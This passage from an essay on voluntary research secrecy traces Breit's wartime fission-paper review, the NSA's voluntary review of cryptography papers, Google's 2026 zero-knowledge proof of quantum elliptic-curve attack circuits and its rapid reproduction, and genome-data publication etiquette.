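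Smyth describes a simple procedure in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official American account of the bomb project. Editors who doubted whether to print a paper sent it to Breit, either directly or through the main committee's chairman. Breit usually circulated it to his subcommittee, whose members included Pegram, Wigner and the chemist Harold Urey, and told the editor what they had decided. Sensitive papers went only to a limited number of researchers. Breit promised to publish them eventually with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit.

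Participation was voluntary. Breit relied on reviewers he trusted but who had no formal government clearance, and he named his subcommittee after isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium, as he recalled in an interview with Weart, *Gregory Breit* (1975). Within a year, 237 journals covering every field of research bearing on national defense were cooperating, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*.

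Smyth does not say how many papers were withheld. He praises the scientists' complete cooperation but notes that most physicists soon moved into war work, which cut the number of papers reaching the committee practically to zero. Physicists on secret government projects could publish little. So the committee tested voluntary restraint for perhaps a year or two, though it still nominally existed in June 1945.

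Credit for the withheld work came late. The *Physical Review* printed many of the papers, including those on the discovery of plutonium, in April 1946 (APS News, 2024). That May, Szilard asked Tate to change the date of his reactor paper from February 16 to February 21, 1940, because he had corrected a page after submitting it. As proof, he enclosed a copy of the page that he had mailed to himself at the time.

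### How silence revealed the secret

The absence of American papers was a clue to the secret work. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak published in the *Physical Review* their discovery that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. The paper was of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists, but when Flerov searched foreign journals for responses early in 1942, he found none. He also noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were working on it in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

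It is hard to say how much the letter mattered, because Soviet spies were also sending reports from Britain. But Flerov's inference was correct, and he made it using only a library. Other readers could have noticed too. TIME reported during the war that American scientific publications had adopted voluntary censorship, and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little nonsecret research remained.

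Even an unannounced secret can attract attention if the number of papers in a busy field suddenly drops. Breit's reviewers let harmless papers through, which might have helped hide the drop. But to hide it fully, well-known physicists would have had to keep publishing on fission at close to their old rate, and most of them had gone into war work.

### Testing the explanations

Joliot's refusal to keep silent only partly explains the failure in 1939, even though his Paris group worked quickly and was one of only two doing the key experiment. Fermi, at Columbia, wanted to publish as soon as he heard of the first French paper, before Joliot had refused. Columbia could have stayed silent alone, as Szilard wanted, but that probably wouldn't have changed Joliot's mind, since his group soon estimated the number of neutrons for itself.

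The French had good reason to doubt the pact. As far as they knew, its only promoters were two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. The cable that Szilard had mentioned took almost two months to arrive, and Fermi's letter suggested that nothing had changed. Weart thinks an appeal from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have seemed more plausible. Breit, by contrast, had a position in the National Academy. Some colleagues were prejudiced against Szilard, so Breit left him off the list of reviewers. But distrust doesn't explain the split at Columbia, where the physicists knew each other well and disagreed about whether secrecy was right or useful.

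Recorded submission dates can't explain why physicists kept silent in 1940 but not in 1939, because Weisskopf had already offered them by cable in 1939. The dates protected an author's claim to a discovery, but they would not have helped the French raise money.

Having a coordinator did more to widen the range of papers checked than to make physicists willing to withhold them. Fermi's carbon figure and Turner's paper, perhaps the two most important results, stayed out of print because Szilard and Pegram dealt with them case by case, before Breit's system was running. McMillan and Abelson didn't know that their result was dangerous, so a pact among people who understood the danger could not have stopped them from publishing, but a committee that saw papers before publication could have.

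The war best explains why physicists became willing to withhold their papers, although Americans kept publishing for months after it began. Opinion shifted as Germany overran western Europe. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed a plan to restrict publication six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis".

Pegram ruled for publication in 1939 and against it in the spring of 1940, although he was dealing with the same two physicists and Breit's committee was not yet at work. The war had changed in the meantime, but so had Columbia's position, because French physicists were no longer publishing and Fermi had less to lose by waiting.

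## What became of cryptographers' voluntary review by the NSA?

Around 1980, American cryptographers got a voluntary review system. Unlike Breit's committee, where physicists reviewed other physicists' papers during a war, this system operated in peacetime, and an intelligence agency, the NSA, reviewed the papers.

In public-key cryptography, each person has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message to them and a private key that decrypts it, so strangers can write to each other in secret without first agreeing on a secret key. The NSA worried that foreign governments would learn from published research how to make ciphers the agency couldn't break, or would realize how weak their existing ones were.

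### Threats, secrecy orders and grants

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the agency accepted that they had used no secret material but still regarded the technique as classified. Hellman had asked the agency's staff which areas of research to avoid, but they wouldn't tell him.

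In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium with similar papers. He warned that the authors and the institute could face prosecution under arms export law, which covered cryptography. Meyer gave only his home address, but *Science* journalists discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency disowned the letter, and its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

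Stanford's lawyer concluded that publication was legal and said the university would defend Hellman in court but could not serve a jail sentence for him. On the lawyer's advice, Hellman presented the papers of two of his students, Steve Pohlig and Ralph Merkle, while they stood on stage. At MIT, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had invented RSA, the best-known public-key system. They stopped distributing their paper while lawyers considered the letter, then resumed, according to a history by the computing society ACM (1994). The government did not prosecute anyone.

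The next clash involved patents. In October 1977, the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that George Davida, one of its computer scientists, had invented. Six months later, the Patent Office invoked the Invention Secrecy Act and forbade Davida to describe the device to anyone but federal agencies, under penalty of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office didn't justify the order or say how long it would last or whether Davida could appeal (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). Three engineers in Seattle also received a secrecy order, for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. Both cases caused an outcry, and the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

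The NSA also tried to influence research through grants. From 1977, the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, sent the NSA cryptography proposals for comment but kept the final decision. The NSA did not object to an early proposal from Rivest, who used the money to develop RSA. According to the NSA's internal history, the proposal was worded so generally that reviewers "did not spot the threat".

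In the summer of 1980, the NSA objected to new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. It told the NSF that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the two apply to the NSA for funding instead. Adleman feared that the agency would then classify his work. After the White House stepped in, both agencies agreed to fund cryptography. Adleman's NSA grant required him to report anything that might need classifying and to delay publishing it for up to 60 days during a review. MIT objected to applying those terms to Rivest, since it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA whenever it sent them to outside experts for comment. It was evidently willing to show the agency its papers, but not to accept a contract that could delay them. Rivest got his grant in September 1981 on renegotiated terms.

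### The Public Cryptography Study Group

An NSA panel gave Inman three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or ask researchers to cooperate voluntarily. He seems to have tried for a law first, but neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted one. Existing law was little help, since the Justice Department had advised in 1978 that using the arms export rules to stop private scientists from publishing cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional (Pierce, 1984, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*).

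At Inman's request, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980, with money from the NSF. Its nine members included Davida, the NSA's general counsel, university administrators, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies.

The group first considered making authors submit all cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. It rejected this partly because its members, who had neither sought nor received security clearances, couldn't tell how much secrecy was necessary. It also thought researchers would be more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system.

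Under the recommended scheme, initially a two-year trial, the NSA would consult the technical societies and then announce the research areas in which it wanted to see manuscripts. Authors would send it those manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would promptly request any changes, deletions or delays it wanted and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Even after an appeal, neither the author nor the journal would have to comply.

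Davida alone dissented, opposing any restraint. He argued that basic research is hard to separate from knowledge that applies directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a first step to a compulsory one and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were needed.

No compulsory review followed, but officials used the possibility as a threat. In April 1982, Robert MacNeil said on The MacNeil-Lehrer Report (1982) that Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, had twice warned scientists that the government might impose restraint if they didn't practice it themselves. That August, according to Pierce, three government departments used the arms export rules to force more than 100 unclassified papers out of an optical engineering conference in San Diego. Cryptographers were legally free to ignore the NSA, but some may have submitted papers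 to head off compulsory restrictions.

### How many papers the NSA reviewed

By the time of Wallerstein's 1982 account, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It judged that two had implications for national security, and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so if the system had been running for about two years, cryptographers had submitted more than a fifth of their papers.

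The NSA was not entirely satisfied, though. It disliked the precedent, and it saw a danger in reviewing papers for security while journals were reviewing them for publication. It worried most that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, would slip through, and it expected this risk to grow as commercial interest drew more researchers into the field.

Wallerstein doubted that the arrangement would transfer easily to other sciences. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and few of their papers caused problems. The NSA also used cryptography itself, so it could judge what a paper meant, but the government would have struggled to do this in most other fields.

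Two years later, Pierce said the scheme had failed, quoting a claim that the people it was meant for had "all but officially ignored" it. But the quotation came from a book published in 1982, and submissions had grown a good deal since. By 1984, authors had submitted about 200 papers. The NSA said that it had challenged nine of them, about 4.5%, and that authors had changed six and withdrawn three. The rate in 1982 was similar, at 4%. Pierce was right that many cryptographers resented the scheme (one had turned down an NSF grant for fear of NSA control), but plenty were using it.

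Accounts of what happened next conflict. According to the 1994 ACM history, the two-year experiment was still going after 14 years, and the NSA had asked for few changes. Some authors had withheld papers at the NSA's request, but the history reports no long-term chilling effect. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) agrees, but its source is the ACM history, so it adds little independent support. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the system lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied.

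Both accounts could be true if the procedure formally remained in place while fewer and fewer authors used it. The lack of complaints recorded in 1994 is consistent with either a system that worked well or one that most people had stopped noticing. A count of submissions for the late 1980s and early 1990s would help settle the question. The NSA said in 1989 that it approved about 93% of the papers it received, but the total number submitted would be needed to tell whether submissions had kept up with the growth of the field.

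### Merkle's paper

By 1989, Ralph Merkle, one of the two students who had stood on stage in 1977, was working at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto and had written a paper on fast encryption in software. The government's Data Encryption Standard (DES) was meant for special hardware, and Merkle estimated that in software it ran 5 to 10 times slower than an equally secure cipher designed for software. His own design could encrypt 4 to 8 million bits a second on a workstation of the time.

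Xerox showed Merkle's paper to the government while seeking a license to export a program. Its executives said the NSA had asked them not to publish, but an NSA spokeswoman said the agency had no record of reviewing the paper (Markoff, 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*). Xerox decided not to publish. Merkle had already given copies to several colleagues for comment, and one of them passed a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco. In July, Gilmore sent it out over Usenet, which reached more than 8,000 sites around the world.

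In *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, Gilmore (1989) gave his reasons for publishing the paper. He wrote that a division of Xerox sold a lot to the NSA and that the agency had threatened to take its business away, but that he sold nothing to the NSA himself. Xerox's vice president for research denied that NSA pressure had played any part. The export rules exempted information that was already published and available to the public, so Gilmore also offered printed copies to anyone for $10, which removed the legal obstacle to sending the paper abroad.

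Merkle had wanted the paper released, according to Gilmore, but he wrote to the sites that received it to say he disagreed with what Gilmore had done. Gilmore could not face criminal charges, and Xerox chose not to sue.

This may not count as a failure of the study group's scheme, since the paper reached the government through an export application. But it does support the NSA's worry about reviewing papers that were already in circulation. Once several people had copies, Xerox's decision not to publish held only as long as all of them went along with it. Hellman, quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, made a similar point about the law Inman had wanted when he said researchers would "give 100 talks before they submit it for publication". To keep a result secret, review would have to happen before colleagues see a draft, which is much earlier than most authors would accept.

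### Why the system faded

The field's growth probably weakened voluntary review the most. A few dozen researchers who knew one another could reach a common understanding with the agency, but newcomers had taken no part in it. Even if authors had remained just as cooperative, more sensitive papers would have escaped review as the field grew. Suppose authors submit only three-quarters of their papers for review and 4.5% of all papers are sensitive. About one sensitive paper a year would escape review in a field that publishes 100 papers a year, compared with about 11 in a field that publishes 1,000.

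Much of the growth came from commercial demand. In *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, a 1981 study for the Commerce Department, Walling, Parker and Wood found more than two dozen firms selling encryption equipment. Banks and other businesses were starting to need protection that the government wasn't going to provide. But commercial demand didn't always weaken restraint. If Gilmore's account is right, Xerox held the paper back because it did business with the NSA.

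Demand for encryption also weakened the NSA's case for holding papers back, because unprotected computers had become a security problem too. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments had adopted the new ciphers more slowly than he had feared. He added that if he faced the choice again, he would want to know how soon good encryption could protect American companies. According to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), the agency shifted in the mid-1990s from delaying the use of cryptography in communications networks to helping secure them.

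The scheme could not reach researchers abroad, but they probably mattered less in its early years. Walling and colleagues counted dozens of cryptography papers over the previous five years, mostly by Americans, so the NSA could hope to see much of the field's work by asking one country's scientists. Even so, a minority who don't take part can undermine a voluntary system. Pierce writes that the American government's voluntary press censorship during the First World War largely failed because publications that weren't taking part printed the censored information. Compliance was generally good in the Second World War, when the Office of Censorship issued a narrow code that identified particular types of military information.

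Distrust of the NSA explains why some cryptographers never took part, but it is a poor explanation for a later decline in submissions. The agency wanted to go on reading foreign messages, so it had an interest in keeping good ciphers out of print, and it could not fully explain its objections without revealing secrets. In 1989 Davida was still accusing it of bullying academics. But distrust was probably at its worst around 1980, just before submissions grew, and the ACM history found that researchers' fears had eased by 1994.

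The scheme also gave authors little in return. Breit had promised physicists that their withheld papers would eventually appear with the original dates, but by Wallerstein's account the study group's scheme had no such provision. It also did not protect authors who removed a result from a paper if a rival published the same result. The closest thing to a favor came when the NSA apparently helped get a secrecy order lifted from a patent application by Shamir and others.

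Authors seem to have tolerated this system because it restricted them so little. They could submit to a journal without waiting for the NSA, they kept the final say, and about 19 times out of 20 the agency had no objection. The system was never tested on a result that would have made its author famous. Hellman's recollections suggest how such a test might have gone. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that during the fight over his own papers, he stopped asking what was right and thought instead about how much impact he could have.

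## Can a laboratory prove a result without publishing it?

A laboratory that withholds a result normally gets no credit for it, and outsiders cannot check that the result is real. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about it, might solve both problems. A laboratory could use one to show that it has a result while keeping the method secret. Google Quantum AI tried this in March 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that he had never before seen anyone announce a new mathematical result that way.

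### Google's quantum circuits

The result concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, a public-key system that protects web traffic, electronic passports and Bitcoin transactions. No ordinary computer can feasibly work out a user's private key from the public one. A large quantum computer could do so using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody has built a large enough machine, but researchers can design the circuit (the sequence of elementary operations) it would run and count the resources required.

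Researchers estimating what a quantum attack would require mainly count logical qubits and Toffoli gates. Logical qubits are the machine's working memory, and each consists of hundreds of physical qubits that together correct errors. Toffoli gates are resource-intensive elementary operations, and their number largely determines how long the calculation takes. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, reported that a quantum computer could break a 256-bit key with at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or with at most 1,450 and 70 million. The best earlier design of this kind needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits. The team estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break the key in minutes, a nearly 20-fold reduction in the number of physical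 qubits required.

Craig Gidney of Google found the main improvement about a year before he told the story in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026). He had published similar work openly, but this time he met resistance. Some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their vulnerable cryptography in time, so the circuits could help attackers more than defenders. Defenders still needed to know how few resources an attack now required, because if they overestimated the requirements, they might delay replacing their cryptography. Cryptocurrencies also depend on public confidence, which an alarming estimate without evidence could needlessly damage. Publishing the figures with a zero-knowledge proof was a compromise.

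Google was a first mover. It discussed the disclosure with the US government and then, in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026), urged other research teams "to do the same to keep people safe."

### What the proof established

Bernstein and Gregory (2026), in *A quick look at zero-knowledge proofs*, explain the idea with a coloring puzzle. A prover claims to have colored a network of points with three colors so that no two linked points match. To convince a skeptic without revealing the coloring, the prover swaps the colors around at random, locks each point's color in a box, and lets the skeptic choose one link. The prover then unlocks the two boxes at its ends. If the colors differ, they repeat the process. The skeptic sees only two different colors each round, which reveals nothing about the overall pattern. If the prover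 is cheating, at least one link must join matching points, so in a network with ten links the skeptic has at least a one in ten chance of choosing such a link each round. After 100 rounds, a cheat has at most about one chance in 38,000 of escaping detection.

Google's proof was about a circuit rather than a coloring, and it did not need a skeptic to ask questions. The researchers wrote a program that takes the secret circuit as input and performs four steps.

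1. It computes a hash of the circuit, a short digital fingerprint that the researchers can publish without revealing the circuit.
2. It uses the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 random-looking test inputs, so that the researchers can't simply choose easy ones.
3. It simulates the circuit on every input and checks the answers. An ordinary computer can do this because the circuit belongs to a class that is easy to simulate.
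4. It counts the qubits and Toffoli gates and checks that both are within the stated limits.

The researchers ran the program inside software that also produces a short proof that the program ran correctly. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit.

A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would have at most a 0.99^9,024 chance of passing every test, or about one in 2^130. The chance has to be that small because a cheat could keep making trivial changes to a bad circuit, getting new test inputs each time, until one version passed. A circuit that was wrong on one input in 1,000 would pass about once in 8,000 attempts, so the proof can't rule out an error rate that low. This matters little, because Shor's algorithm still works if a small share of the answers are wrong.

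The tests covered only point addition, an arithmetic step that Shor's algorithm repeats many times and that accounts for most of the resources it needs. For the version with fewer qubits, the proven limits were 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. Readers have to work out the total for the full attack using published methods. The attack takes 28 point additions, each with table lookups that add about 197,000 gates, and it needs 16 more qubits overall. The total is 28 × (2.7 million + 0.197 million), or about 81 million gates, and 1,191 qubits, which is within the 90 million gates and 1,200 qubits that Google announced.

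Symbolic Software, a cryptography consultancy, pointed out in *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* that the proof did not cover the circuit for the complete attack. The proof also did not cover the figure of 500,000 physical qubits, which assumes low error rates that nobody has yet achieved in a machine that large. Symbolic Software also objected that outsiders could only confirm a claim Google had chosen, and could not look for further savings or mistakes in the design. It considered Google very credible but worried about less credible groups using the same method.

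### How the secret came out

Two weeks after the announcement, the security company Trail of Bits produced a false proof that passed Google's own check and appeared to beat Google on every measure. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the company exploited flaws in the checking software and made no progress on quantum circuits. Google fixed the flaws, and its scientific claim stood. But the episode showed that people who rely on such a proof are trusting programmers instead of quantum scientists. Trail of Bits could find the flaws only because Google had published the checking program with good instructions.

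On June 1, about two months after Google's announcement, Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits and the code to build them. The circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) use about 1.4% more qubits than Google's and about 11% fewer Toffoli gates. The figures below are for one point addition.

| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
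|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Google's team had already published the main idea. The most demanding part of point addition is a kind of multiplication, and in an October 2025 paper about a different quantum algorithm, the team had described a way to do it with less memory. Schrottenloher adapted the method. His circuit runs a version of Euclid's algorithm, a procedure for finding common divisors, and saves a compact record of the steps. It then replays them on a second pair of numbers, so it never has to hold both pairs in memory at once. Gidney admitted the team had known that anyone could uncover the secret by reading its earlier papers, and had not expected it to last the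 year.

### Did the announcement help rivals?

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher and concluded, "We should just publish openly." Even without the clue, he would not have expected the secret to last, because quantum circuits share many components and an improvement to one tends to improve others. He also gave three reasons why zero-knowledge proofs will fail for this purpose.

The best-supported reason is that announcing a secret attracts attention. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and Gidney thought wide publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. In 1942 Flerov had to infer from missing papers that there was a secret, whereas Google told everyone what it had found and how good it was. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. Gidney's example is George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought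 they were homework. Finally, criminals and governments learn from a proof whom to threaten. Gidney thought it would be idiotic to publish one if quantum computers that could run the attack already existed.

The timing gives some support to the worry about attention. Gidney had the improvement for roughly ten months before the announcement, and the clue was in print for about five of those months, but nobody published a match until two months after the announcement. However, Schrottenloher was already an expert on this problem, according to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026), and may have been about to find the circuits anyway.

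Gidney wrote that Google's paper also led directly to a public contest to improve point-addition circuits. In one such contest, ECDSA.Fail, more than 100 people and their AI agents competed to reduce the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reported that competitors had cut this score to less than half of Google's by late July. The contest's task was slightly easier than a real attack's, but a version of the winning circuit adapted for an attack needed 1,162 qubits and 1.7 million gates, fewer of both than either of Google's circuits. In October, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) described a circuit with 893 qubits.

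Bischoff wrote in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that Google's secrecy had "backfired". The secrecy did fail, but it is less clear that it reduced the resources needed for attacks more than open publication would have. If Google had released the circuits in March, rivals would have had less of a mystery to solve but a better starting point.

AI makes the problem worse because the results that are easiest to prove without publishing may also be among the easiest to rediscover. A proof like Google's requires a program that can check the result quickly, and AI agents can use the same kind of program to test thousands of guesses. *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) describes AI models that proposed circuits while a separate program checked and scored them. The circuits beat the best known designs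 on both qubits and Toffoli gates in seven of eight tasks. In the eighth, the models found a new method for modular inversion, a resource-intensive step in attacks on elliptic curves.

### The case for a proof

Google's proof gave planners an estimate they could use at once. Before anyone had reproduced the circuits, Symbolic Software advised its clients to design all new systems with post-quantum cryptography, even though it disliked how Google had presented the evidence. The proof did not satisfy everyone, however. Two days after Google's statement, a writer on a mailing list about post-quantum standards asked in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026) whether anyone had reviewed the attack independently. The writer usually doubted claims with missing details but took this one more seriously because of the authors' reputations.

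Google also kept much of the credit. Schrottenloher's paper credits Babbush and colleagues with the improvement and compares its own figures with theirs. If Google had said nothing, most people would probably regard Schrottenloher as the discoverer. A proof can therefore reduce, though probably not eliminate, what a laboratory loses by withholding its methods. Trail of Bits notes that researchers tend to cite and build on papers that explain their methods.

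Gidney called the benefits of the proof negligible, and for quantum circuits that seems about right. Nobody could have run the attack during those two months, and Google does not plan to finish its own move to post-quantum cryptography until 2029. Two months of secrecy would help much more where attackers can use a result immediately and defenders can repair the weakness in weeks. The people writing the repair would still need the details, but a proof could persuade everyone else to prepare to install it. Google's result was also unusually hard to keep secret because the main idea was already in print. A result whose main idea was unpublished might stay secret longer.

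Experts on computer security mostly opposed secrecy even before Schrottenloher's paper. When Aaronson heard of Google's plan, he thought of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who calculated in 1940 how much uranium a bomb would need and did not publish. The cryptographers and security researchers he most respected rejected the comparison. They told him that decades of experience in their field favored publication, and that users of vulnerable systems might need some alarm.

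### Did other groups follow?

No other quantum group appears to have adopted the practice. A team at Tsinghua and Peking universities released open-source circuits with 1,333 qubits in April, according to *Chinese Researchers Cut ECC Qubit Requirements to 1,333 with Open-Source Circuits* (2026). Their preprint came out days after Google's appeal, so they had probably finished the work before hearing it. But they published a smaller design, with 835 qubits, in July. Schrottenloher knew Google's reasons for withholding its circuits but chose the older practice of making results fully reproducible. He said a full discussion of Google's arguments was beyond the scope of his paper.

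Even some of Google's team helped with open work. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, an author of the Google paper, also co-wrote the ECDSA.Fail paper, and Gidney and a Google colleague commented on its drafts. In September, Long and colleagues still described Google's own circuits as unpublished.

The practice therefore did not spread beyond Google, its first adopter. Google had asked other groups to hold back without first getting promises from any of them. By June its rivals had nothing to gain by following its example, because similar circuits were public and Gidney, one of the authors, was recommending open publication.

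### Simpler ways to prove a result

If a laboratory only wants credit, it can publish a hash of its paper and release the paper later. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that the laboratory had written those exact words by the date it published the hash. Commenters on Aaronson's post pointed out that 17th-century scientists used anagrams in much the same way. Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a scrambled Latin phrase and explained it two years later. A hash takes almost no effort to produce and need not reveal the paper's subject to rivals. But nobody else can check whether the paper is correct until the laboratory releases it, so Google could not have used a hash to persuade planners.

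A laboratory that can already carry out an attack can demonstrate it. Aaronson compared Google's proof to the contests of the 1500s, in which mathematicians showed they could solve certain equations by solving problems set by their rivals. Someone who had broken a cipher could similarly ask a critic to encrypt a message and then decrypt it. Google couldn't do this without a large quantum computer. Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to do it for the weaknesses they found in 2026, but either a demonstration or a useful zero-knowledge proof would reveal which standards are affected.

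Trusted reviewers can check much more than a program can. They could have read Google's full design, followed the reasoning from point addition to the complete attack, and judged whether the hardware assumptions were sensible. They could also assess a biology experiment, which no program can rerun. But the public has to trust the reviewers, and each one might leak the result, as the spread of Merkle's paper among colleagues showed. For a result like Google's, a laboratory could sensibly give the public a proof and have a few reviewers check everything the proof leaves out.

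### Proving that rivals are holding back

Google's proof showed that Google had a result. A laboratory deciding whether to practice restraint also needs to know whether its rivals are doing so, and no zero-knowledge proof can show that. A laboratory cannot prove it has a circuit without having one, but it can hide a circuit by producing no proof, and it will then look exactly like a laboratory that has found nothing. Some other group may have discovered similar circuits in 2025 and kept them quiet or passed them to a government, and Google's proof could not have revealed this.

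A proof also doesn't prevent a laboratory from publishing the result later. Google could have published its circuits the next day, and the proof would have remained valid. An outside reviewer with access to a laboratory's internal records might find results it had not declared, but could not guarantee that the laboratory would keep them secret.

A proof can show that the first laboratory to withhold a result really has one. Without a proof, rivals may suspect that the laboratory is bluffing, or exaggerating a modest result to look responsible. Google removed most of that doubt, but its rivals still published.

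## Why do genome scientists wait for the data's producers to publish first?

Large sequencing centres often put genome data online before publishing anything about it. Other groups may study the data at once, but by custom they let the centre that produced it publish the first overall analysis. The custom exists to protect credit, and nobody delays these papers because they are dangerous. In return for waiting, the other groups get the data months or years early, whereas Google offered its rivals nothing when it asked them to hold back.

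### The head start that Bermuda removed

The Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to sequence human DNA, ran from 1990 to 2003. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) recounts that under a 1992 policy, the project's American funders gave laboratories six months to deposit their data, partly so that the laboratories could gain some scientific advantage from their work. In February 1996, about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda and agreed that sequencing centres would release any assembled stretch of human DNA longer than 1,000 base pairs, preferably daily. These Bermuda Principles replaced the six-month allowance, so a rival could read a centre's data almost as soon as the centre's own analysts could.

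John Sulston of the Sanger Centre in England and Robert Waterston of Washington University in St. Louis proposed the rule. They had shared data this way while sequencing a nematode worm, because it helped laboratories catch errors and avoid duplicating work. Daily release also made it harder for anyone to patent genes whose function nobody knew. In the worm project, the producers waited for others to use the data first. One speaker at Bermuda said the central laboratories "strictly refrain from using it before anybody else does".

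Maynard Olson, a leading yeast geneticist, boycotted the meeting. He favored open data but thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to check that its machines were working properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, of a nonprofit sequencing institute in Maryland, didn't mind some centres releasing data nightly but objected to requiring it of everyone.

Some governments had commercial reasons to resist. Germany had promised a group of drug companies three months of privileged access to its data. In March 1997, the heads of the two American genome programs warned the German research ministry that keeping this arrangement would exclude Germany from the project. By the 1998 meeting, the ministry had exempted its human sequencing groups from the arrangement. Japan's funding agency agreed through an unwritten understanding. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a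 British charity, could apply this much pressure because together they paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing. But some centres were still releasing data only quarterly in 1997.

Producers were under pressure at Bermuda to release their data. The project took longer to settle what users owed them in return, revising its rules several times between 1998 and 2003.

### Celera and the Fort Lauderdale meeting

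In May 1998, Venter announced a company, later named Celera Genomics, that would race the public project to sequence the human genome. Celera planned to sell subscriptions to its database and release data to the public every three months. It could freely use everything the public centres put online, but they could not use its data on the same terms. The two sides agreed to call the race a tie in 2000 and published draft genomes in 2001, the public project in *Nature* and Celera in *Science*. *Science* accepted Celera's paper without requiring full public access to the data behind it, which started a wide dispute about authors' obligations to share data.

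Celera's subscription business did not last. *More on celera genomics data release* (Garrett, 2005) quotes a *Nature* report that the company was about to put all its genome data in public databases. But the public centres had already learned from the race that a competitor could take their data without giving anything back.

In January 2003, the Wellcome Trust brought about 40 people to Fort Lauderdale, Florida, including sequencers, computational biologists, database managers and journal editors. The Trust's report of the meeting, *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003), divided responsibility among three groups. Funders would require free release and pay for producers to analyze their own data. Producers would release data immediately and publish a description of their plans for it. Users would cite the producers and respect their interest in publishing first.

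The report relied on etiquette, not rules, to get users to wait. It said there should be "no restrictions on the use of the data" and told producers to accept occasional breaches of etiquette as a necessary risk. The participants knew that they could not guarantee producers the first publication without restrictions that would defeat the purpose of early release. But they also worried that good scientists would stop joining such projects if others kept publishing ahead of them.

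Some users may have found even this too restrictive. Three months later, in a letter to *Nature* titled *Unrestricted free access works and must continue*, Salzberg, Birney and colleagues (2003) argued that large genome centres should work under different rules from ordinary laboratories, and that restricting data would encourage factions.

### The Toronto Statement

Genome Canada and other funders called another meeting in Toronto in May 2009. Ewan Birney, who had signed the 2003 letter, was the first-named author of the resulting statement. It gave producers more definite protection than Fort Lauderdale had, and advised them to publish a "marker paper" at the start of a project, describing the data they would produce and the analyses they planned. They could ask for a protected period, but it should cover only global analyses (those of the whole dataset) and ideally end within a year. Anyone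 could publish other work on the data at any time, as long as they cited the source.

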